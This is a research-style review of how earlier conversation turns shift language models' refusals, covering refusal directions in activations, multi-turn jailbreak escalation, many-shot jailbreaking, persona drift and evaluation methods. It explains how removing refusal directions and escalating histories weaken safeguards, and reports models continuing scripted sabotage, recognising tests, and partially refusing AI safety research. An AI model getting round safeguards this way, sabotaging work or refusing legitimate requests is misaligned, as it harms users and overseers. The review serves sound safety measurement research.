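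The same message can also be more persuasive inside an existing conversation, though the evidence for this comes from approval decisions rather than safety refusals. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tested language models that approve or deny customers' requests under a written policy. After a denial, the researchers sent the same message, containing an unverified claim from the customer, both as a follow-up in the original conversation and as a written appeal attached to a fresh request. Both versions gave the customer a second try. Some models had significantly higher approval rates for the follow-up, and those gaps persisted when the researchers resampled the policies.

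History therefore still has a real effect after the control, though its size for typical harmful requests is unknown. In the commitment test, the refusal rate fell 36 points, from 53% to 17%. That drop probably isn't typical, because Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered in a pilot test, which left plenty of room for change. The drop equals a shift of about 1.0 on the score line. If a model that refuses a cold request 99.9% of the time shifted by the same distance, it would still refuse about 98% of the time.

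These experiments also don't show whether the earlier turns change the model's refusal threshold or its discrimination between harmful and harmless requests. If only the threshold rose in the commitment test, a model that had refused 5% of harmless chemistry questions would refuse about 0.4% of them after the earlier answer. If it still refused 5%, its discrimination would have fallen by about 1.0. Meincke and colleagues sent only requests for regulated substances, so their results fit either explanation.

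## What changes inside the model

Refusal rates can't show why earlier turns change a model's answer, because different causes can produce the same rate. With open models, researchers can also examine the *activations*, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. Llama-3-8B computes 4,096 of them per token at every layer. Researchers often read them just before the reply begins, because a model that doesn't reason first must begin to refuse or answer at that point.

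### The refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers collect some requests that a model refuses and others that it answers. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other:

v = μ(refused) − μ(answered).

Here μ is an average and v is the refusal direction. To place a new request, they project its activations, h, onto v:

score = (h · v) / |v|.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (5, 2) for refused requests and (1, 5) for answered ones. The difference between these averages is (4, −3), which has length 5. Projecting onto this direction gives 2.8 for the refused average and −2.2 for the answered one. A new request at (4, 3) projects to 1.4, which is 72% of the way from the answered average to the refused one along this direction.

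Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing a model's activations along this direction changes whether the model refuses, whereas the score alone would show only a correlation. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), removing the direction can reduce refusals of harmful instructions, and amplifying it can make the model refuse harmless ones.

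The result depends on which requests go into the two groups. If the refused requests are harmful and the answered ones harmless, the difference also captures whatever else separates dangerous text from ordinary text. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using only harmful requests and comparing those the model refused with those it answered.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

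In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. A model could therefore represent a request as dangerous and still answer it. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-oss-20b sometimes identified the danger in its written reasoning and then answered anyway. Joad and colleagues cite Zhao's work as showing that signs of harmfulness may already be present at the last token of the user's message, before the markers that open the reply.

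A fall in refusals could mean that a history lowered a request's danger score or that it raised the model's cut-off. Measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals separately could help distinguish the two. A lower harmfulness signal would point to a lower score, while a weaker refusal signal with an unchanged harmfulness signal would point to a higher cut-off. The match is loose, since nobody has shown that either signal works exactly like a quantity in the threshold model.

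Refusal itself has more than one direction. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions with missing information and false refusals. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability or information.

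Amplifying any of these directions still had much the same effect. The researchers chose 200 test prompts, half harmful and half benign, so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. As they amplified a direction, both refusal rates rose towards 100%. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the response, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information. Amplification therefore lowered the refusal threshold without making the model better at discriminating between harmful and benign prompts. The test could hardly have revealed a loss of discrimination, because the choice of prompts had already set d', the measure of discrimination, to zero.

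Removing a direction had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply and false refusals fell almost to zero. But the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests it had other reasons to decline, such as missing information. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals more broadly.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a subject or style. A researcher who measured only the safety direction could therefore miss the cause of some refusals in long conversations, where a model may decline because it can't find a fact in the text.

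In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four open models that reason before replying. For each prompt, they generated five chains of reasoning, then five replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain agreed more often than replies from different chains, so the reasoning affected whether the model refused.

In one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome on prompts where the result varied most. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning produced average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, over 15 continuations each. GPT-OSS-20B reached its decision more gradually. Removing a refusal direction from the four models was less reliable than in models without reasoning, and it typically reduced their scores on ordinary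 reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the conversation history, but their results suggest that a small change in the history could reverse a decision by changing how the reasoning begins, and that a measurement taken before the reasoning would not detect this.

### How history moves the signals

A short, harmless history seems to have little effect on the refusal signal. Kwon and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between a request's activations and the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over all layers. A positive value means the activations lean towards refusal. When they placed one benign exchange on a related subject before each of 200 harmful prompts, the share of prompts with a positive value fell from 93.0% to 89.5%.

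A net change of seven prompts could easily be due to chance, unless nearly all the prompts that changed did so in the same direction. The change is a shift of about 0.2 on the score line used for refusal rates, compared with about 1.0 in the commitment test by Meincke and colleagues. That comparison is rough, because Kwon and colleagues measured a signal and Meincke and colleagues measured behaviour. The signal is also an imperfect guide to danger, since it was positive for only 76.5% of harmful prompts in a larger test without earlier turns.

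Escalating conversations appear to have a much larger effect. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* examined five successful escalations in Llama-3-8B and in a version with circuit breakers. The researchers kept the final, harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the most recent exchanges the model received. A classifier trained on single exchanges then labelled the activations for each token of the reply as harmful or benign.

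As the researchers included more of the conversation, the classifier labelled a smaller share of tokens harmful. In four of the five conversations, this share dropped sharply as soon as they added one earlier exchange. With the full conversation, the reply's activations looked more like those of benign replies than harmful ones. Replacing the conversation with a direct request for the same content consistently raised the share again.

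The researchers also tested which parts of the history mattered. When they put the whole history into a single user message, the results were nearly identical, so the markers showing who had written each part made almost no difference. They then prevented the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies. In some conversations this made the final reply look more harmful, so the earlier replies had been making it look benign. In others it changed little, which suggests that the user's messages were mainly responsible for making it look benign.

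Five successful conversations are not enough to show how often this happens, and the study included no failed ones for comparison. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on test data from single exchanges. But the researchers describe splitting that data by token, so many test tokens probably came from replies that were also in the training data. They acknowledge that the classifier may also respond to differences between long conversations and single exchanges other than harmfulness. A useful control would place the same harmful reply after an equally long harmless conversation.

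The two studies' results are compatible. Kwon and colleagues sent an openly harmful request after one harmless exchange and measured the activations before the reply. The escalating conversations in the other study ended in milder requests that depended on earlier turns, and the researchers measured the activations during a reply that was already harmful. Together, the results suggest that ordinary conversation does little to hide an openly harmful request, but a history that makes the request itself look milder can have a large effect.

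Earlier turns can also affect whether a model complies when the final request stays the same. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reordering the earlier turns, cutting some of them or inserting a refusal made compliance less likely.

### Four possible causes

*Pattern continuation* means that the model produces another reply like those already in the history. Whatever the user wants, past refusals then lead to more refusals, and the same is true of answers. The mixture calculation by Wei and colleagues expresses this idea mathematically.

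*Inferred intent* means that the history changes the model's estimate of what the user is trying to do. If this is the mechanism, the user's messages should matter more than the model's replies, and an earlier harmful request should make the model stricter even if the model answered it.

*Dilution* means that text loses influence as other text accumulates around or after it. This could weaken the effect of a system prompt at the start of a conversation, or of a harmful request followed by a lot of tool output. But a tendency to refuse that comes from training isn't part of the text, so additional turns can't move it further away. Dilution can weaken that tendency only by making the harmful part of the request less noticeable.

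In *persona drift*, the model moves away from its usual assistant character and so becomes less likely to refuse. *The Assistant Axis*, a January 2026 study, linked this drift to more harmful answers. If persona drift explains a fall in refusals, returning the model to its usual character should reverse the fall.

These causes can operate together, but they would produce different results when a researcher edits the history. The table shows how such edits would affect a change in refusal rate if each cause acted alone.

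| Cause | Neutral text replaces only the model's replies | Harmless filler of equal length replaces the history | An intervention restores the assistant persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern continuation | change disappears | change disappears | change remains |
| Inferred intent | change mostly remains | change disappears | change remains |
| Dilution | change remains if the length stays the same | change remains | change remains |
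| Persona drift | change may remain, because user messages cause much of the drift | change disappears | change disappears |

### Removing the model's earlier replies

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) made the first of these edits in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, but measured answer quality instead of refusals. They took real conversations on subjects such as coding, science and creative writing and had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the user's messages with different versions of the history. GPT-5 compared each answer with one based on the full history.

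Replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced equal or better answers, and keeping only the latest exchange was often enough. Keeping all the user's messages but replacing the replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly, while deleting the entire history lowered it substantially. About 36% of the later messages in these conversations could be answered without any history.

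The full history sometimes caused errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data one way, then later asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from its earlier code that didn't belong in the new version, which introduced a bug, but it wrote a correct program when the earlier code was removed from the history. Huang and colleagues call this kind of error context pollution. They also found that full histories could lead models to repeat old material, while summaries shortened the typical answer by about 25%.

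The copied setting is a clear case of pattern continuation, because the user had asked for something else. A model could likewise repeat a refusal, as a phrase or a stance, when it no longer applies. But the main experiment used replies recorded in existing conversations, which the tested models hadn't necessarily written. When each model received its own replies, removing them usually left the quality about the same. The study therefore supports the idea that models copy too much from the history, but it doesn't show that they give special weight to their own words.

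### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that models' drift from their instructions levelled off, rather than growing with each turn until the instructions were lost. They tested three open models in two settings. In one, the model had to follow writing rules while a user kept asking for changes that conflicted with them. In the other, it played a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight.

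At each turn, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens with those of GPT-4.1. They measured the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They then fitted a line to the change in this divergence, D, from one turn to the next:

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + bD(t).

If b is negative, divergences above −a/b tend to shrink and those below it tend to grow, so −a/b is the equilibrium. With a = 4 and b = −0.2, for example, the equilibrium is 20. A conversation that starts with a divergence of 10 moves to 12 and then 13.6, closing a fifth of the remaining gap at each turn.

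Restating the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the estimated equilibrium divergence for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6, or about 14%. For some models, the divergence rose again in the turns after a reminder.

The evidence for an equilibrium is weaker than the equation suggests. An unusually high measurement is likely to be followed by a lower one even when nothing pulls the model back, so random variation alone can make b negative. The writing test also lasted only eight turns, which is too short to show what happens after fifty. Dongre and colleagues add a general bound on the distance from the equilibrium,

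|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ).

Here D* is the equilibrium, λ is a number between 0 and 1, ε is the largest random change per turn and δ is the average strength of the reminders. If δ is larger than ε, the right side eventually becomes negative. A distance can't be negative, so the bound fails in the case where it should show that strong reminders work. The measured effect of the reminders doesn't depend on this bound.

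The study measured how well models kept to a goal. If refusals followed a similar pattern, they would decline quickly and then plateau. Salmani and Lewis's results have roughly that shape, but repeated attempts could also cause a fast early decline, so the shape alone isn't evidence of an equilibrium.

### A formula for tipping points

A model might also change abruptly. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) describes a formula, published in the journal *Patterns*, that predicts when a model will switch from acceptable to undesirable output. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, created it and had described such a formula in preprints earlier in 2026.

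Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, represent pieces of text as vectors. B is the average for a set of desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The vectors P₁, P₂ and so on represent the conversation so far. A dot product such as P₁ · B is larger when P₁ points in the same direction as B. Leaving out a scaling constant, the number of desirable pieces of output before the first undesirable one is

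n* = Σ (Pᵢ · B − Pᵢ · D) e^(Pᵢ · B) / [(B · D − B · B) e^(B · B)],

rounded up, with a minimum of 0. The sum covers every earlier piece of text. If it is negative, the history favours undesirable output and the switch is immediate. If it is positive, desirable output comes first. A later switch then requires B · D to be larger than B · B, which means that each desirable piece makes an undesirable one more likely. Otherwise, desirable output can continue indefinitely.

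Johnson and Huo illustrate this with B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and a neutral question at (0.4, −0.3). For a history containing the neutral question twice, the formula gives an n* of 2. Adding two pieces of text at (0.2, 0.2), which lean towards D, lowers n* to 1. Adding two at (−0.2, −0.2) instead raises it to 4. In this model, earlier text can therefore hasten or delay the switch even when the question stays the same.

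The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases on six small models, but always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13 of them. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* by Johnson and Huo (2026) extends the test to seven models and reports 19 correct predictions out of 21. Leaving out two borderline cases makes it 18 out of 19, the figure that Europa Press reports. All 21 cases come from three questions about whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people.

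Johnson and Huo also found that the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm drew acceptable answers in one order and undesirable ones in another. The sum in the formula is the same in any order, so this version can't explain the result by itself. Order could still matter because the model's own replies become part of the history, and they may differ when the questions come in a different order.

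The formula has a bigger limitation as an account of refusal. The order test used GPT-2, a 2019 model with no safety training, and the 21 cases used GPT-2 and similar models that only continue text, so their switches to undesirable output were not failures to refuse. The tests show that earlier text can redirect a model even without a trained tendency to refuse, which fits pattern continuation, but not when a trained chat model will stop refusing.

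Johnson and Huo analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 real conversations involving 19 people who had come to harm. An undesirable reply was more likely when more of the earlier content had been undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7, where 1 means no association. It was also more likely immediately after an undesirable user message, with an odds ratio of 2.7. The length of the conversation had no significant effect, with an odds ratio of 1.04.

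This is evidence against length as the main cause in those conversations. A persistent topic could still explain the pattern, although Johnson and Huo conclude that it can't. Their evidence is an association, and some people may have discussed dangerous beliefs throughout a conversation, which would produce undesirable replies both early and late. The first comparison by Simhi and colleagues has the same weakness. Johnson and Huo's analysis also didn't test the formula directly, because the records contain text but not the vectors it needs.

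### Which cause fits which effect

Pattern continuation best explains escalation. The strongest evidence is many-shot jailbreaking, where the history contains harmful requests and invented answers to them. Models became more compliant after such a history. If they had inferred intent from it, they should have become more suspicious, since a user who has made many harmful requests is probably making another. The commitment test by Meincke and colleagues also supports this explanation, because a question about one regulated substance gives a model little reason to trust the user with another.

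Inferred intent probably still contributes to gradual escalation. The user's messages look harmless in these conversations, so pattern continuation and a more favourable view of the user would both lead the model to comply. In the five escalations where researchers examined the model's internals, blocking its earlier replies mattered in some conversations and hardly at all in others, so a single cause for all escalations is unlikely.

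The replies that form a pattern apparently don't need to be the model's own, since invented answers and refusals written by another model also had an effect. The small effect of the authorship markers is consistent with this.

The evidence on refusal carryover is harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues found that inserted refusals made models refuse more, as pattern continuation predicts. But every inserted refusal followed a harmful request, which could have made the model suspicious of the user. The refused requests in Jordan's experiments could have had the same effect. Persona drift is a poor explanation for additional refusals, since a model that loses its assistant character should refuse less. If an outside filter blocked the images in ChatGPT, none of the four causes is needed to explain why they were blocked.

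Claude Opus 5 was an exception, answering more judgement questions after it refused an unrelated request. Neither simple pattern continuation nor inferred intent explains this, since the earlier refusal and the provocative request that led to it would both predict more refusals. Jordan's idea that the stated scope of a refusal matters might explain it, if the model uses its earlier explanation as a guide to what it may still answer.

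A single harmless exchange made all nine models in Jordan's experiment less willing to give a negative judgement. This is also hard to explain, because the model had just answered a question, the user had done nothing suspicious, and one exchange is too short for much dilution. Perhaps the models continued the neutral, factual style of their first reply, or the factual question moved them closer to an assistant persona that avoids strong opinions. Nobody has tested either possibility.

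The evidence that dilution explains the effects of length is strongest when later text separates a harmful request from the reply. Repeating the request reduced harmful compliance in the tool experiments, and outside filters missed more unsafe text when harmless text surrounded it. Dilution is less convincing as an explanation for long conversations in general. Length had almost no association with undesirable replies in the analysis of 3,278 conversations, and the additional refusals in very long texts may mean that a model can't find what it needs. Persona drift may matter more in long emotional or philosophical conversations, but the evidence that it weakens refusal comes mainly from cases where a model was assigned a role.

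Researchers could test whether refusals carry over because the model continues a pattern or because it infers bad intent from the user. They could insert a refusal after a plainly harmless question, then send a different harmless request. The user would have done nothing suspicious, so additional refusals would suggest that the model was continuing a pattern. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because the model might treat the inserted refusal as a sign that something was wrong with the user.

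To test why escalation makes a model more compliant, researchers could keep the user's messages and replace the model's answers with neutral text of the same length, as in the first column of the table. If the model then refused as often as it does with no history, its earlier answers caused the change. If it remained more compliant, the cause would more likely be the user's messages or the length of the history. Researchers could distinguish between these by replacing the whole history with filler of equal length.

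Measuring the model's harmfulness and refusal signals just before the final reply would also help distinguish these explanations. If pattern continuation is the cause, the refusal signal should fall while the model still represents the request as harmful. If inferred intent is the cause, the harmfulness signal should fall too. Persona drift is the better explanation if the harmfulness signal stays high and restoring the assistant persona brings the refusals back. For a reasoning model, researchers would need to take the same measurements throughout its reasoning, because its decision can change after the first sentence.

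## How to measure calibration across a long dialogue

A model stays well calibrated over a long dialogue if it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones equally well throughout and shifts its threshold only when the history justifies it. Checking this requires measuring both refusal rates, H and F, at several points in a conversation. Developers' published safety tests include only some of these numbers.

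### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports how often the model refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects in pre-release tests. The requests covered 16 policy areas and seven languages, and each was a single prompt with no earlier turns. Opus 5 declined 0.09% of them through the developer API with no system prompt, and 0.47% with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product. On harmful requests from the same areas, it avoided helping with the harm 96.34% of the time through the API and 98.54% on claude.ai.

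If we treat those last two figures as refusal rates, d' is about 4.9 through the API and 4.8 on claude.ai, while c falls from 0.67 to 0.21. The system prompt therefore seems to make Opus 5 refuse more readily without making it better at telling the requests apart. These estimates are rough because a safe partial answer also counts as avoiding harm, and because the API figures mix runs with and without reasoning, while Opus 5 always reasons on claude.ai.

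For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts specify a user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 scored 69% through the API and 90% on claude.ai. On single prompts about the same subject, it scored 99.28% and 100%.

Opus 5's scores of 99.28% and 69% are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show that the model deteriorates over a conversation. The first is the share of replies that pass, and the second is the share of whole conversations that pass, where a single bad reply fails the conversation. If every reply had an independent 0.72% chance of failing, 93% of ten-reply conversations would still pass. A pass rate of 69% would require a failure rate of about 3.6% per reply, five times as high.

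Earlier turns could cause some of that difference, but so could more difficult users and a stricter grading standard. The single-prompt test measures whether a reply facilitates harm. The multi-turn test uses a rubric written for each subject, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores between subjects. Its reviewers also criticized Opus 5 for faults other than failing to refuse: long, circuitous replies, speculation about diagnoses, and validating users' fears of seeking help.

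The single-prompt and multi-turn tests rank the models differently. Through the API, Claude Mythos 5 had the highest single-prompt score on suicide and self-harm, 99.67%, and the lowest multi-turn score, 54%. The multi-turn ranking is uncertain because the margins of error are wide (14 points for Mythos 5 and 9 for Opus 5).

Anthropic ran largely the same tests on a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. It declined none of the harmless single prompts through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. On suicide and self-harm, it scored 99.30% on single prompts and 60% on conversations through the API, and 94% on conversations on claude.ai. Reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted in long conversations, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A single verdict on a whole conversation can't show when such a change happened.

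In the main safety tests for both models, Anthropic reports false-refusal rates only for single prompts. Most of the simulated users in its multi-turn tests are working towards something harmful, so a model that refused everything could do well on many of those tests.

The closest thing to a multi-turn measure of false refusals is an audit by Anthropic. One model probes another in about 3,200 sessions, many containing several conversations, and a judge model rates each session for over-refusal and several dozen other qualities. Opus 5 over-refused less than Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 but slightly more than Mythos 5. The sessions include attempted misuse as well as routine work, and Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The scores don't show how often a harmless user would be refused.

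The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Opus 5 before release. The model partially refused to help with AI safety research in 11.1% of cases, compared with 7.2% for Mythos 5. The 11.1% rate is more than a hundred times the rate on harmless single prompts. The tasks were very different and the count includes partial refusals, so the gap is not evidence about the effect of earlier turns. It does show that refusal rates can differ greatly between sets of harmless requests.

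OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, which is the right pair of measures. GPT-6 Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the legitimate requests followed any earlier turns. OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. This tests whether a model detects danger that builds up over several turns, but not whether it misclassifies a harmless user, such as a crime novelist, as dangerous.

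### Matched histories

A better test sends the same final requests, some harmful and some harmless, after different histories. Five kinds of history separate the main effects:

- cold, with no earlier turns;
- benign, with ordinary exchanges on a neutral subject;
- sensitive, with harmless questions about an alarming subject, all answered;
- refused, with borderline requests that the model declined;
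- answered, with the same borderline requests, which the model answered.

The refused and answered histories should contain identical user messages, so that only the model's replies differ. Every condition except the cold one should have a history of about the same length. The benign history is needed because Jordan's controls showed that even one harmless exchange can change the next answer. Comparing it with the cold condition gives the effect of having any history, and comparing it with the sensitive history gives the effect of the subject.

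The table shows hypothetical results.

| History | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 95% | 2% | 3.70 | 0.20 |
| Benign | 95% | 3% | 3.53 | 0.12 |
| Sensitive | 96% | 6% | 3.31 | −0.10 |
| Refused | 98% | 15% | 3.09 | −0.51 |
| Answered | 85% | 1% | 3.36 | 0.65 |

c differs by about 1.2 between the refused and answered histories, while d' differs by less than 0.3. The model's own earlier decisions would therefore have shifted its threshold much more than its discrimination. A study that used only harmless requests would have shown that earlier answers reduced F to 1%, which looks like an improvement, but it would have missed the rise in harmful compliance from 5% to 15%.

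A label assigned to a request on its own may not hold when the request follows earlier turns. Someone therefore has to check each combination of history and request, and either drop the combinations where the right answer changes or analyse them separately.

To report results by turn, researchers can copy a conversation at turns 2, 10, 20 and 40, send the test request in each copy, and then discard the copy. The original conversation continues without the request, so a refusal at turn 10 can't influence the result at turn 20. Researchers also send each request only once at each point, which prevents the repeated-tries problem.

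The number of requests determines how small a change the test can detect. With n harmful and n harmless requests, the standard error of d' is approximately

SE(d') = √{ H(1 − H) / [n φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n φ(z(F))²] },

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The standard error of c is half as large. With 200 requests of each kind, H at 95% and F at 5%, the 95% interval is 3.29 ± 0.41 for d' and 0 ± 0.21 for c. With 1,000 of each, the margins shrink to about 0.19 and 0.09.

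Changes in F take far more data to detect when refusals are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1%, a study would need about 4,700 harmless requests after each history, compared with only about 200 for a rise from 10% to 20%. Borderline prompts that a model sometimes refuses are therefore much more efficient for finding an effect of history, but ordinary prompts are still needed to estimate how often users will encounter it.

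Repeating a request adds less information than using a new one. Anthropic's election tests have 12 scenarios, each run ten times, for 120 conversations. Opus 5 scored 91% on claude.ai with a margin of 5 points, which is about what 120 independent conversations would give. But ten runs of one scenario tend to have similar outcomes. If their correlation is 0.3, the variance is larger by a factor of

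1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7.

The 120 conversations then give about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the margin is closer to 10 points. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* handles this better in its main tests of harmful tasks. The researchers sampled eight replies to each of three phrasings of a task, averaged them, and calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks.

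Results for individual requests matter too, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. In the study's comparison of single- and multi-turn versions of AgentHarm, refusal rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Much of that average came from Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 7.5% of harmful tasks in the single-turn version and 31.6% in the multi-turn one. The other seven models differed by an average of 3.8 points.

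When the researchers compared the two versions task by task, the verdicts differed 11.5% of the time, even though the average refusal rate across models rose by only 2.3 points. The single-turn test was therefore a fair guide to a model's overall refusal rate in most cases, but less reliable for any particular task. The comparison is rough, because the multi-turn figure counts only runs that ended in a refusal.

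### Scripted and live histories

Researchers can write the conversation history in advance or let the model produce its own replies. A scripted history is identical for every model, which allows exact comparisons, but it may contain replies the tested model would never have written. The AI Security Institute used scripted histories when it gave Claude models research tasks in which the assistant had apparently already begun sabotaging the work. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5.

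A script can therefore expose large differences that ordinary tests miss. But the institute found that, when asked, all the models could reliably distinguish its tests from real use. A model that recognizes an artificial history might behave better than it would with a real user.

Live histories avoid out-of-character replies, but each model ends up in a different conversation, and a model that refuses early faces different messages later. If we then sort the conversations by whether a refusal occurred, we mix the effect of the refusal with the effect of whatever caused it, as in the first analysis by Simhi and colleagues.

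A compromise is to let the model hold live conversations, save them and replay the saved text before every test request. To create one history with refusals and another with answers, researchers can sample replies to each borderline message until they have both a refusal and an answer. The replies in both histories are then the model's own words. This works only for messages that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so the results may not apply to clearer cases.

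### Simulated users that refuse or drift

Live tests usually need a second model to play the user, and that model can also fail. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 against an automated attacker. In early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of the requests to write an attack, so Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the attacker. The fine-tuned model still refused three times during the experiment, always in conversations with Gemini.

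Each of those refusals used up a round without sending Gemini anything, which makes Gemini look more resistant than it was. The distortion was probably small, because Gemini's five conversations averaged 8.2 rounds, or 41 in total, and the 3 lost rounds were about 7% of those. Owiredu-Ashley instead describes the loss as 3 of Gemini's 10 possible turns.

In preliminary conversations of up to 30 turns, the attacker also drifted. It began to abandon its goal after about 15 turns, and by turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the other model for its insights. A test with that attacker would record safe replies late in the conversation even from a model with no defences. Owiredu-Ashley therefore limited conversations to ten rounds and instructed the attacker not to adopt the other model's tone.

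In the main experiment, 4 of 15 attacks succeeded, three in the first round and one in the second. In the other 11 conversations, the replies settled into refusals by rounds 6 to 10. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models may have recognized persistent bad intent and become stricter. Weaker attacks in later rounds could produce the same pattern.

The average scores are harder still to interpret. A conversation ended when an attack succeeded, so the later averages include only conversations in which the model had resisted until then. Average compliance would therefore have fallen after the second round even if no model had changed. The experiment also ran only one conversation for each pairing of model and goal, and the 95% interval for the 27% success rate runs from about 8% to 55%. The experiment can't settle whether persistence weakens or strengthens refusal, but it shows how to find failures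 of the test itself.

The remedy is to log every message from the simulated user, count those that were refusals or strayed from the goal, and report results with and without them. Simulated harmless users need the same check, because if one makes a harmful request, a correct refusal will look like a false one.

Attackers should also get the same number of attempts. OpenAI reports the results of its multi-turn jailbreak tests as a function of the number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The results therefore show how much extra attempts help the attacker, which a single success rate would not.

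### What the judge sees and counts

ADVERSA used the three models under test as its judges. They scored each reply from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (complete and usable help). All three gave each successful attack at least a 4. They disagreed mainly over whether a reply was a plain refusal (1) or one that acknowledged the topic or offered alternatives (2). For example, GPT-5.2's first reply in one conversation received scores of 1, 2 and 1.

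That disagreement doesn't affect the count of successful attacks. It needn't affect a study of false refusals either, as long as the researchers decide beforehand to count both scores as refusals. The boundary between declining and giving a partial answer matters more, because it determines whether a harmless user got any help.

The judges saw the attacker's goal and the current reply, but no earlier turns. Without those turns, a judge may miss that a reply such as "Yes, double the amount" is dangerous. A judge who sees the whole conversation can interpret that reply, but may also expect a model that has refused twice to refuse again, and so read an ambiguous reply as a refusal.

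One solution is to use two kinds of judge, one that sees the full conversation and one that doesn't. A judge without the history can usually tell whether a reply declines the request, as in Jordan's experiment. Deciding whether the reply should have declined requires the history, so that task can go to a judge with the full conversation, along with any replies that make no sense alone. Giving both judges a sample of the same replies would show how much the history affects their verdicts.

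Researchers also have to separate refusals from replies in which the model says it is unable to do the task, especially in long dialogues. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* includes harmless tasks that ask a model to carry out an action, such as sending a message, when it has no tools. Gemma-4-12B cited harm or gave no reason when declining 37.4% of these tasks, and cited only its lack of tools for another 44.5%. Counting both as refusals would raise F from 37.4% to 81.9%, with no change in how dangerous the model judges the tasks to be.

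The researchers had a second judge reassess eight models' replies to harmful requests, using 40 replies from each model. The two judges agreed on 95% of the replies from Gemma-4-12B but only 67.5% of those from Ministral-3-8B. Ministral's refusal rate was much further from 100% than the other models', so more of its replies were probably borderline. A judge that does well on clear refusals may therefore do much worse on the borderline replies that a study of shifting thresholds depends on.

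Agreement statistics can mislead when judges give most replies the same label. If two judges each label 95% of replies as refusals, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance. If their raw agreement is 95%, Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.47, while Gwet's AC1, an alternative designed for lopsided data, is 0.94. Reporting the raw counts lets readers see why the two statistics differ.

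When false refusals are rare, judging errors can outnumber them. Suppose a model refuses 0.5% of harmless requests, and the judge catches every refusal but also mislabels 1% of the answers as refusals. The measured rate will be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. A person can correct this quickly by reading only the replies that the judge flagged, because there are few of them.

### Filters, versions and accounts

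Anthropic ran its main single- and multi-turn tests without the outside filters used in its finished products. It also repeated part of its audit of Opus 5 with filters that could end a conversation or pass a flagged request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The filtered system scored slightly worse on several measures, including cooperation with prohibited hacking, because Opus 4.8 was more willing to help. Anthropic still considers the whole system safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing serious harm.

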